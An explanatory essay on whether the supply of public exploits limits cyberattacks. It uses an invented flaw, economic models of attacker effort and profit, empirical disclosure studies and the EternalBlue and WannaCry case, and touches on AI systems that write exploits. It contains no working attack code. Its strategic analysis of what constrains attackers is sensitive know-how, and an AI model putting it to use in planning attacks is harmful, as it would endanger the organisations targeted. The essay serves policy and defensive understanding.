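# Whether publicly disclosed exploits are what limits cyberattacks

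## Exploits, disclosure and what it means for something to limit attacks

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or misuse a computer system without its owner's consent. Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Security researchers publish a lot of exploit code, partly so that defenders can test their own systems. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, collected 48,709 pieces of public demonstration code for 21,849 vulnerabilities made public between 1999 and early 2020.

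People disagree about how much the supply of exploits matters. If exploits are the main thing attackers lack, then each published exploit, and each AI system that writes new ones, should lead to more attacks. But a larger supply changes little if attackers already have more exploits than they can use. In that case, attacks are limited by something else, such as skill, staff time, money or the number of poorly protected systems.

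### The life of one flaw

Docklane is an invented program that accounting firms and clinics run on a server to exchange files with clients. On 2 March, a researcher discovers that Docklane sometimes skips its password check and treats a stranger as the administrator. This is a vulnerability under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the public numbering of flaws. The rules also cover insecure default settings. They don't cover attacks that take a website offline by sheer volume of traffic, so those attacks need no vulnerability in this sense.

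On 5 March the researcher reports the flaw to Docklane's maker. The usual procedure is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that often mediates between finders and makers, divides it into phases. After someone discovers and reports a flaw, the maker validates the report, ranks it against other work and prepares a remedy. The public then learns of the flaw, and after that users can install the fix. The parties keep quiet until the public announcement, an arrangement known as an embargo, because CERT/CC holds that announcing a problem without a remedy can favour attackers until the remedy arrives. An embargoed flaw is more likely to leak as more parties join and time passes, and a second person may find it independently.

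During the embargo the maker reserves a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program authorises many software makers to assign these identifiers for their own products. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the maker must reject the identifier. Counts of CVEs therefore leave out the flaws that criminals or intelligence agencies find and keep secret.

On 1 June the maker discloses the flaw and releases a patch, a corrected version of the program. The patch protects only those who install it. Some firms do so the same day, while others take years.

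On 4 June another researcher posts a proof of concept, which is published code meant to show that a vulnerability can be used. This one only crashes a Docklane server. Suciu and colleagues point out that many proofs of concept do no more than cause a crash, and that attackers often cannot use them directly. They reserve the term functional exploit for code that achieves the full effect the flaw allows, and found that the existence of a proof of concept poorly predicted whether anyone would develop a functional exploit. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A proof of vulnerability shows, in an isolated test, that a program breaks a security rule, while a proof of exploitability shows that an attacker gains something concrete on a realistic installation, such as the power to read files or run code.

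A reliable Docklane exploit appears on 20 June. On 27 June a criminal group uses it to steal client files from an accounting firm. The flaw now counts as exploited in the wild, meaning that someone has used it in a real attack on systems whose owners did not consent. The time to exploit, measured from disclosure to the first known attack, is 26 days. Because the flaw was already public, it is an n-day. If the group had attacked on 20 May, before disclosure and before the patch, it would have been a zero-day. Shakevsky and colleagues use the term "zero-day" differently, for any undocumented flaw in the latest release of a product, whether or not anyone has attacked it. In July the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds Docklane to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). The security firm VulnCheck keeps a separate list.

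Mixing up these dates can distort a study's results. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks and recorded separate dates for discovery, report, the maker's acknowledgement, disclosure, public exploit, attack and patch. In its first measurement, 40% of the attack dates were wrong because one data feed had logged the publication of exploits as attacks.

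### The steps of an attack

Breaking in through a flaw is one part of a cyberattack. Analysts often describe the whole attack as an attack chain, the sequence of steps from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. The best-known version, from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps. The table applies them to the Docklane theft.

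| Step | What the attacker does | The Docklane theft |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies a target | The group looks for firms with unpatched servers |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | It joins the exploit to its own malicious program |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | It sends them to the firm's server |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw | The server accepts the group as administrator |
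| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | The malicious program stays on the server |
| Command and control | Directs the foothold from outside | The group sends orders from a machine it rents |
| Actions on objectives | Pursues the goal | It copies client files and demands payment |

Initial access is the step in which an attacker first gets into a network, here through the Docklane server. Lateral movement is moving from that first machine to others in the same network, such as the one that holds the payroll. A failure at any step in the chain can stop the entire attack, according to slides for a Black Hat (2014) webcast on the model.

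The chain also shows what an attacker needs besides an exploit. The group needs a way in, though a stolen password or a deceptive email would have worked as well as the Docklane flaw. It needs people with the skill and time to find the valuable files without setting off alarms. It needs infrastructure, such as rented servers, and money to pay for it. It needs a motive, and because that motive is profit, it also needs a way to collect and spend a ransom. Lastly, it needs an exposed target, a firm that runs Docklane and has not patched it.

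States need a different mixture. Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber forces, writes in War on the Rocks that they need people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He ranks people first, and these include linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers as well as technicians. He adds that known exploits can work very well for an attacker who understands the target, although zero-days get much of the public attention.

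### Necessary inputs and binding constraints

An input is necessary if an attack fails without it. It is a binding constraint if having more of it, with everything else unchanged, would increase the number of successful attacks or the harm they do. At any given moment, most necessary inputs are not binding constraints. A bakery needs water to make bread, but a second tap will not help it bake more loaves if its oven is already full.

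Suppose that the group behind the Docklane theft has exploits that would open 500 firms a year. Its staff have time to work through the networks of 20, and its one negotiator can handle 12 ransom demands. If every completed attack needs all three, the yearly total is the smallest of the numbers:

completed attacks = min(500, 20, 12) = 12

The group needs exploits, since without them the total would be zero, but they are not what limits it, because tripling the 500 would leave the total at 12. Adding a second and third negotiator would raise the total to 20. Three negotiators could handle 36 demands, but staff time would then be the limit. More exploits would help the group only if it could deal with more than 500 victims a year.

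Other attackers face other limits. A student with time and a grudge who can't write exploit code may be unable to attack at all until someone publishes a working exploit. An intelligence agency with hundreds of trained staff may want the mail of one ministry. If that ministry patches within hours, public exploits are of little use to the agency, and its limit may be the lack of a flaw that nobody else knows. Analysts who compare attackers often use a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The same published exploit can matter a great deal to attackers at one level of such a scale and hardly at all to those at another.

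Taking the smallest number is a simplification, because attackers can substitute one input for another. They can buy exploits, stolen passwords and other people's labour, and they can turn working hours into skill through months of practice. So an exploit can change a group's methods without changing the number of attacks it carries out. If the Docklane thieves would otherwise have used stolen passwords against 12 other firms, the new exploit changes the victims but not the total number of attacks. Counting only the attacks that used the exploit would not reveal this. Models of how attackers choose among targets and methods are meant to account for it.

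A step can be hard for attackers without being what limits attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) define a bottleneck as a stage of the attack chain that presents significant hurdles, and estimate it from the time, effort and knowledge the stage has traditionally required. They argue that vulnerability research and exploit development have kept complex attacks limited to well-resourced groups, and that AI could make both much easier. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, so it is a bottleneck by their definition, but it limits only those attackers who have no easier route to the same goal.

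### Three meanings of access

"Access to exploits" can mean knowledge of a flaw, possession of working code, or the ability to use that code in an operation. In the Docklane story, these three came at different times and to different people.

The maker publicly disclosed the flaw on 1 June. From then on, anyone could learn that unpatched servers were open to attack, and a skilled programmer could start writing an exploit. Most readers of the announcement knew about the flaw but could not exploit it.

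The crash demonstration of 4 June made working code easier to develop but was not enough for a theft. Working code followed on 20 June. Attackers do not have to wait for publication, since they can write code themselves or buy it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had records of a public proof of concept for only 1,367 of the 3,758 attacked flaws they studied, about 36%. Such records are incomplete, so the true share is probably higher, but the figure is still evidence against the idea that attackers mostly wait for others to publish.

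Operational ability covers the rest of an attack: choosing a firm, staying unnoticed, moving through its network and turning stolen files into money. No publication about Docklane supplied any of that. Suciu and colleagues make the same distinction. They define exploitability as the likelihood that somebody will develop a functional exploit, and write that whether attackers can use it against real targets depends on patching delays, network defences and the attackers' own choices.

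Each meaning implies a different remedy. Embargoes restrict knowledge, and researchers restrict working code when they describe a flaw but withhold the exploit. Reducing operational ability requires defenders to detect intruders sooner or police to seize servers and payments. A finding that one measure works or fails does not apply to the others.

### Why the question matters now

AI systems have made it much easier to find flaws and to produce working exploit code. Anthropic writes that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at launch. Shakevsky and colleagues, a university team, ran their AI-based system on 50 widely used programs and obtained 510 proofs of exploitability. Because human checking was slow, they had time to select only 100 for manual review and disclosure, and they had received 12 CVE identifiers when they published.

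Developers have responded by withholding some of what their models find. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand quantum computers.

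The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They disclosed that weaknesses exist but withheld the knowledge an attacker would need to write exploit code. Withholding that knowledge makes sense only if some capable attacker lacks it and could use it.

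The remedy also takes longer than a patch for Docklane, because organisations everywhere have to move their systems to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives organisations more time to move, though nobody can say how much. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

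Whether cheaper exploits will lead to more attacks is disputed. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. They wrote that AI was making sophisticated capabilities cheaper and more accessible, and that hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure would face a swarm of attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

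The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, takes the opposite view of vulnerability research. He argues that most groups of attackers already get what they want through simple phishing (deceptive messages), stolen passwords and known CVEs, so a lack of new flaws is not what limits them, and a machine that finds more would not change that. Using a new exploit against real targets also takes more skill and infrastructure than running a phishing business. Saxe says that chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes have led to far less fraud and misinformation than earlier forecasts predicted.

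One of Saxe's readers objected that reported US losses to internet fraud rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. This increase weakens the analogy, but it does not show that AI caused it, since losses were already rising before capable chatbots became widely available in late 2022.

Part of the disagreement is about which input AI supplies. Saxe writes about the discovery of flaws, while the companies' warning covers attack capabilities in general, including skill and working hours. Analysts use the word uplift for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. The extortion group described earlier would get no uplift from an AI system that produced only exploits, and would still complete 12 attacks a year. A system that could also search the stolen files and conduct the ransom talks might let it complete hundreds.

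## Theory: how attackers choose targets and spend their effort

The Docklane example treated an attacker's inputs as separate stocks and took the smallest as the limit. It left out that an attack can fail at any step, however well supplied the attacker is, and that a crew can move its hours between tasks. Two simple models account for both facts and give a first estimate of how much free exploits would help attackers.

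### A chain of probabilities

Suppose that a crew gets into 80% of the networks it attacks. Once inside, it avoids detection half the time, and half of those times it finds files worth stealing. A quarter of the firms it then threatens pay. The chance that an attack ends in a payment is the product of the four:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05

At that rate, 400 attempts bring in 20 payments. An exploit that always got attackers into the network would raise the total to 25, while doubling the share of firms that pay would raise it to 40. Making a step always succeed divides the overall success rate by that step's current probability of success, so the gain is large only where attackers usually fail. For example, a crew that gets into one network in 20 could have 20 times as many successes with a perfect exploit.

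Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses the same multiplication to study what happens if AI lets attackers try far more often. If a target has n defences and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past them all is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

An attacker who must get past ten defences, each of which fails 43% of the time, has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in five attempts. Each extra defence multiplies the attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3, so three more defences outweigh a tenfold increase in attempts.

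The attempts must be independent. Lohn points out that worms and botnets repeat one technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. A thousand people who run the same public exploit against the same server are therefore making roughly one independent attempt, far fewer than if each used a different exploit.

Better exploits could also raise p, the chance that an attempt gets past each defence. If each defence failed 60% of the time instead of 43%, an attempt's chance of getting past all ten would rise about 28-fold. The odds are similarly sensitive in Lohn's model of attackers who remember how they beat each defence but risk detection with every try. With 15 defences that take an average of 20 tries each, and a 5% chance of detection per try, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers succeeds. If exploits cut the average to 10 tries, the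 same formula makes at least one breach almost certain. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks, but that small losses in defence can undo that protection just as quickly.

### A budget of hours

The chain of probabilities leaves out the time each attempt takes. Suppose a crew has 2,000 working hours a year and, for each victim, spends 10 hours on exploits and 90 on everything else. The 90 hours cover choosing firms, moving through networks, sorting files and negotiating, and include time lost on attacks that fail.

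victims per year = 2,000 ÷ (10 + 90) = 20

Free exploits would save the crew 10 hours and raise its total to about 22. Halving the other work would raise it to about 36. If exploit work takes up a share s of a crew's time, free exploits multiply its output by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is only 1.11 for this crew. This multiplier varies widely with how attackers divide their time, as these invented cases show.

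| Attacker | Exploit hours per victim | Other hours per victim | Victims a year now | With free exploits | With other work halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom crew | 10 | 90 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| Team that writes a new exploit for each target | 400 | 100 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Novice who cannot write exploits and has no other way in | Not possible | 400 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gains also grow as software takes over more of the work. Removing the ransom crew's 10 exploit hours per victim lets it attack two more firms a year. If software then did 80 of the remaining 90 hours of work, the crew would need only 10 hours per victim and could attack 200 firms a year.

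These calculations can overstate the value of saved time. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes how attackers meet diminishing returns. A crew picks the easiest targets first, so its twenty-first victim may take more than 90 hours. Criminals may also hold back because they fear retaliation. As an example, the institute cites a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Such a gang might leave extra capacity unused.

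These calculations can also understate the value of an exploit, because a good one may shorten the other work. For example, a crew that gains an administrator's account through the exploit can skip much of the lateral movement. If free exploits also cut the 90 hours to 60, the yearly total would be 33.

### Fixed costs and costs per victim

The ransom crew works on one firm at a time, but other criminals attack thousands of machines at once and can spread the fixed cost of an exploit over many victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked much less than doubles its cost. Mass phishing and self-spreading malware are scalable, but attacks that require researching or talking to each victim are not.

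Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop, and each infected machine earns $5 and costs $3 to handle. The attacker breaks even at 25,000 machines. If 200,000 machines run the vulnerable program, the attacker will infect as many as possible even after paying $50,000, so a free exploit would increase the profit but not the number of victims. If only 5,000 machines run the program, nobody will pay $50,000 to attack them. But if the exploit cost $1,000, the break-even point would fall to 500 machines and the program would be worth attacking.

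The price of exploits affects which programs criminals attack, and the cost per victim affects how many of each program's users they attack. If exploit prices fell, criminals could start attacking users of obscure software, while users of popular software could remain about as safe as before.

### Why most insecure people escape harm

Billions of people reuse passwords and put off updates, yet most of them lose nothing to attacks in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. The usual view in security, that a system is as strong as its weakest link, is true for one defender who faces one determined attacker, but there are far too few attackers to study every internet user and find each person's weakness.

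A criminal who attacks a crowd earns the average result across everyone attacked, including all the failures. If pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain from that person, f is the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole campaign, then:

expected profit = (1 − f) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …) − C

Florêncio and Herley apply this to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do so, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 criminals try this, they all reach the same account and have to share the money in it. The dog owner is safe because finding her costs an attacker more than her account is worth.

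Competition between attackers also limits the value of a published exploit, because everyone who runs it reaches the same unpatched machines. A panellist quoted by the Golden Gate Institute describes ransomware crews rushing to use each attractive, low-cost exploit. Within a couple of weeks, the panellist says, they have "used up" the vulnerable organisations, and attacks subside until the next exploit appears.

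In Herley's account of criminal business, an attacker must find people worth attacking, get into their machines, and turn that access into money. An exploit helps the attacker get in, but it doesn't identify rich or careless victims. If one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile target and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it.

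Herley's example of the third task is the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules therefore limited the business, while stolen passwords were so plentiful that they sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

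This reasoning covers criminals who seek money from large numbers of people. Florêncio and Herley exclude spies, vandals and anyone who wants one particular victim. The reasoning also depends on personal attention to each victim being expensive. Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that attacks that require effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of people, however clever the exploit. If AI can research and talk to each victim for a few cents, that conclusion weakens, whether or not exploits become cheaper.

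### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) treats a criminal's choice of when to adopt a new exploit as an investment decision. The attacker already has an exploit that works on many machines. It earns less each month as owners install patches, but it costs almost nothing to keep using. A new exploit has a large initial cost, so the attacker does best to wait until the old one has lost much of its value.

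In the model, the best time to introduce a new exploit is:

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. M is the number of machines that the new exploit reaches but the old one does not. Attackers wait longer when the new exploit is expensive and act sooner when it reaches many new machines. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no new machines, so a work-averse attacker should ignore that flaw.

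Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on data from the security company Symantec, collected in July 2013. The data covered more than a million computers, some of them for up to three years. From it they compiled 2,324,500 records, each describing a pair of attacks on similar systems and the delay between them. If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually target the same flaw as the first, sometimes a flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version.

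Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common in all four types of software studied. A second attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins, but the results for servers were mixed.

Internet Explorer was an exception. Attackers had used two different flaws in version 7, which the model predicts they should rarely do. The researchers traced the exception to one pair of flaws with almost identical exploit code. Someone had made the second exploit by rearranging the first and renaming its variables, which took almost no work. This is only one case, but it suggests that attackers do pick up extra exploits when they take very little work to produce.

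*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. How quickly new exploits appeared depended on how often the software changed, not on how long people had known about the flaw. This counts against the idea that mass attackers are limited by a lack of knowledge about flaws.

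However, Allodi and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their data. Perhaps only a handful of people can write reliable exploits, and everyone else reuses old ones because there is nothing new to buy. A shortage of exploits would then limit attacks. The researchers doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not observe the exploit writers and so could not rule it out. The statistical model also explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. In addition, Symantec could record only attacks that its products recognised, and these came from mass attackers rather than groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

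### Easier methods and the growth of fraud

Saxe extends work aversion from exploits to every method an attacker might use. He argues that people choose the easiest way to their goal that is available in their social and economic setting. He asks which groups a lack of vulnerability research is holding back, and what they would do without that obstacle. He does not claim that nobody would benefit from new exploits, but he gives no figures for how many groups are held back.

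One of Saxe's readers objected to his comparison with chatbots and cloned voices by citing a roughly fivefold rise in reported losses, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that rise. But losses grew fastest before capable chatbots were widely available, by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 21% to 33% in each year since. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in 2025, or about 4% of losses. The true share may be higher, since victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

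Complaints grew from 791,790 in 2020 to 1,008,597 in 2025, much more slowly than losses. The average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, to $20,699. Phishing complaints fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while reported phishing losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The data would therefore support Saxe if we counted attacks, but his critic if we counted the money lost.

The figures support Saxe on the narrower question of exploits. Fraud made up 85% of the losses in 2025. The largest source was cryptocurrency investment scams, at $7.2 billion, which the FBI attributes largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run them. These scams depend mainly on labour. Complaints involving cryptocurrency totalled $11.4 billion. Because no bank can reverse cryptocurrency payments, they remove part of the difficulty Herley saw in turning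 access into money.

By contrast, ransomware, data breaches, malicious software, botnets and phone-number hijacking accounted for about $518 million, or 2.5% of losses. These are the crimes most likely to involve exploits, though many do not. The FBI warns that its ransomware figure of $32 million is artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and because some victims report no loss. The figures therefore show that criminals can take billions without exploits, but they don't measure how much harm exploits do.

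### The case that cheap exploits would change the picture

In January 2026, after AI agents had written more than 40 exploits for one flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, the security researcher Sean Heelan published a forecast, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He advises people to assume that states and criminal groups will soon be limited by computing rather than by the number of hackers they employ. He measures computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for.

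Heelan gives two conditions for a task to become industrial in this sense. An AI agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and it must have a fast and accurate way to check them. Exploit development meets both. The agent can practise on its own copy of the program, and a test can show at once whether the exploit does something the program should forbid. A group that wants more exploits can then buy more tokens.

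Heelan acknowledges that breaking into a live network is harder to industrialise. An agent can't work out every move in advance, and one mistake may alert the defenders and end the operation. He suggests watching whether AI can automate the work of engineers who keep large online services running, since they also search for solutions on live systems where one wrong action can be disastrous. If companies can sell AI agents that do this work, similar agents can probably operate inside a victim's network. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated this work.

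In the hours model, the size of the effect depends on how much of the ransom crew's work AI replaces. If AI replaces only exploit work, the crew goes from 20 victims to 22. If it replaces nearly all the work, the number of victims is no longer limited by the crew's 2,000 hours and depends on how much computing the crew can afford.

Even without such agents, cheap exploits would probably lead to attacks that nobody attempts today. Rare software would become worth attacking, as the break-even calculation showed. Novices with no other way in could start attacking. Groups that now save their zero-days for important targets, because each use risks revealing the flaw, could use them freely. Allodi and colleagues allow for this too. When a new exploit costs nothing, their work-averse attacker has no reason to wait and becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models.

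The rush of attacks after each attractive exploit supports the same conclusion. If ransomware attacks surge whenever an easy-to-use exploit appears, the crews must have had spare time or been able to drop other work. A steady supply of such exploits could then keep attacks at a permanently higher level. However, the panellist gave no counts, and attackers might have hit some of those victims by another method anyway.

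### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about a world in which working exploits are abundant.

| Theory | If exploits become abundant | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of probabilities | Attackers who usually fail to get in gain the most | Crews that already get in easily gain just as much |
| Hours budget | Ordinary crews gain about a tenth, and teams that write their own exploits gain several-fold | Ordinary crews multiply their victims while their other work takes as long as before |
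| Fixed costs | Attacks spread to less common software | New attacks stay on the same popular programs |
| Work aversion (Allodi and colleagues) | Attackers replace exploits sooner, but extra exploits for the same software version add few victims | Attackers keep old exploits for years although new ones are free |
| Average profit (Florêncio and Herley) | Harm from mass attacks rises only if the average attack becomes more profitable | Unprofitable mass attacks become common and persist |
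| Easier methods (Saxe) | Most groups continue with phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws | Ordinary criminals abandon these methods for new exploits |
| Industrialisation (Heelan) | Exploit output follows spending on computing, even in groups with few skilled staff | Output still depends on the number of skilled staff |

A rise in the number of flaws that criminals attack would fit several rows of the table, and it would not show that more people are suffering harm. A rise in the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit would also be ambiguous. If the total number of break-ins stays level, attackers have probably switched methods. If the total also grows, and the rest of an attack takes as much work as before, a shortage of exploits was probably holding some attackers back.

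## What happens to attacks when a flaw or exploit becomes public

When a software maker discloses a flaw, attackers everywhere can learn about it on the same day. Researchers can count attacks before and after that date, or compare flaws that became public in different ways. These comparisons are the closest anyone has come to a causal test of whether access to exploits limits attacks, but they are not experiments, because nobody picks the flaws or the dates at random. For example, a maker may disclose a flaw because someone has noticed attacks on it, and those attacks might have kept growing even without the disclosure.

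### One flaw before and after disclosure

A honeypot is a decoy computer that researchers connect to the internet to see who attacks it. It has no real users, so attacks are easy to tell apart from ordinary traffic. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit them in records from 14 honeypots that ran several operating systems. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and showed attempts to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

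In each period a flaw was either secret, published without a patch, or patched. If disclosure helps attackers, attacks on published flaws should grow faster than attacks on secret ones. Across eight such comparisons, publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per machine per day, but nearly all of that average comes from three in January 2003. In the other five, the effect is close to zero. A second method, which compared each flaw with itself as its status changed, gave only 0.11 extra attacks a day.

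The results for patches are even less stable. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day according to one method, but increased them by 0.17 a day according to the other. The timing of attacks is clearer evidence that patches help attackers. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after when the maker published the flaw and the patch together. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches contain information that helps attackers write exploits sooner.

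The researchers recorded 153 cases in which someone attacked a particular flaw during a particular period, and in 37 of them the flaw was not yet public. Honeypots, however, record only attempts and cannot show how many would have succeeded against a real company. They also attract crude, automated attacks and miss attackers who target a specific victim.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's products. The company had kept records of the programs that users downloaded, including malicious ones that nobody had recognised at the time. When Symantec later linked a file to a particular flaw, the researchers could check when the file first appeared in those records. They found 18 zero-days, which they define as flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure. Nobody had previously identified 11 of these as zero-days.

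In Bilge and Dumitras's study of 18 flaws, attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the machines studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files that used each flaw rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think the main reason is that other criminals built proven exploits into their own malware.

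The factor of 100,000 is hard to interpret. The researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and this change may account for part of the increase. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. The pattern is still consistent with a few attackers keeping a flaw to themselves until disclosure makes it available to other attackers. But it doesn't show whether those other attackers were already attacking the same people through older flaws. If they were, disclosure changed their method and may have added no victims.

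### Quiet and immediate disclosure

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing flaws that all became public, some after being disclosed privately and others immediately. In 2006 and 2007 two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, bought flaws from independent researchers. Unlike a researcher who posts a flaw on a public mailing list, such a programme can inform the maker and protect its own customers before attackers find out. But an attacker who studies the filters that protect those customers may work out which flaw they block.

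Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) compared the two routes in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at clients of the security firm SecureWorks. These systems watch a network for traffic that matches known attacks. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws with usable data. Selling a flaw through one of the programmes made no measurable difference to whether attackers ever exploited it. Attacks on flaws sold this way seemed to start later, but the evidence for this was weak. These flaws also produced about 28% fewer alerts.

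The journal version, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012), reached the stronger conclusion that disclosure through these markets slowed the spread of attacks, lowered the risk of exploitation and reduced the number of attempts. However, the programmes may have bought unusual flaws. In the 2008 data, they bought relatively few that an attacker could use over the internet. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could do so only for those that the public database recorded.

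Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used security alerts from 960 firms to compare full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the product's maker or security companies. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, especially in periods when many other flaws became public. However, the total number of attacks was about the same under both, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

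The two researchers argue in the LSE Business Review that this happens because full disclosure prompts defenders to protect themselves faster, and attackers switch to other flaws once their attacks stop working. If a lack of usable flaws had been holding these attackers back, early disclosure should have increased the total number of attacks, but it mostly changed when they happened.

The same number of attempts can do more harm in the first week than in the third month, because more firms are still unprepared. Alerts also do not show which attempts succeeded. The firms in the study paid for professional monitoring, so they probably reacted faster than a clinic or a small shop would.

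### EternalBlue

Averages over hundreds of flaws can hide the effect of one exceptional exploit. The best-known example is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) used in secret for years, according to former officials. It exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it let an attacker run programs on another machine without a password or any mistake by the machine's user.

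Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017 in the versions of Windows it still supported. Skilled programmers could then study the patch and try to write an exploit, but there was no large outbreak over the next month. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Within weeks, criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on other people's computers.

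On 12 May the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft then released patches for versions of Windows it no longer supported, such as Windows XP. The US and British governments blame North Korea for the attack.

WannaCry allows an unusually direct comparison because its operators had used an almost identical version before they added EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit. Symantec found that earlier version at a handful of organisations between February and April, where it had spread through stolen passwords. The operators already had the ransomware, the infrastructure and the motive, but they reached hundreds of thousands of machines only after adding the exploit.

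The attackers had a month to build such an exploit from Microsoft's patch before the leak, and there is no sign that they produced anything comparable. They may have lacked the skill, or the work may have needed much more than a month. Either way, they were missing working code, even though the flaw had been public knowledge since March.

On 27 June, Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, destructive malware that entered companies through a tampered update of a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach patched computers. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Without EternalBlue the attack would probably have been slower and smaller, but the service could still have entered companies through the update and spread the malware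 with stolen passwords.

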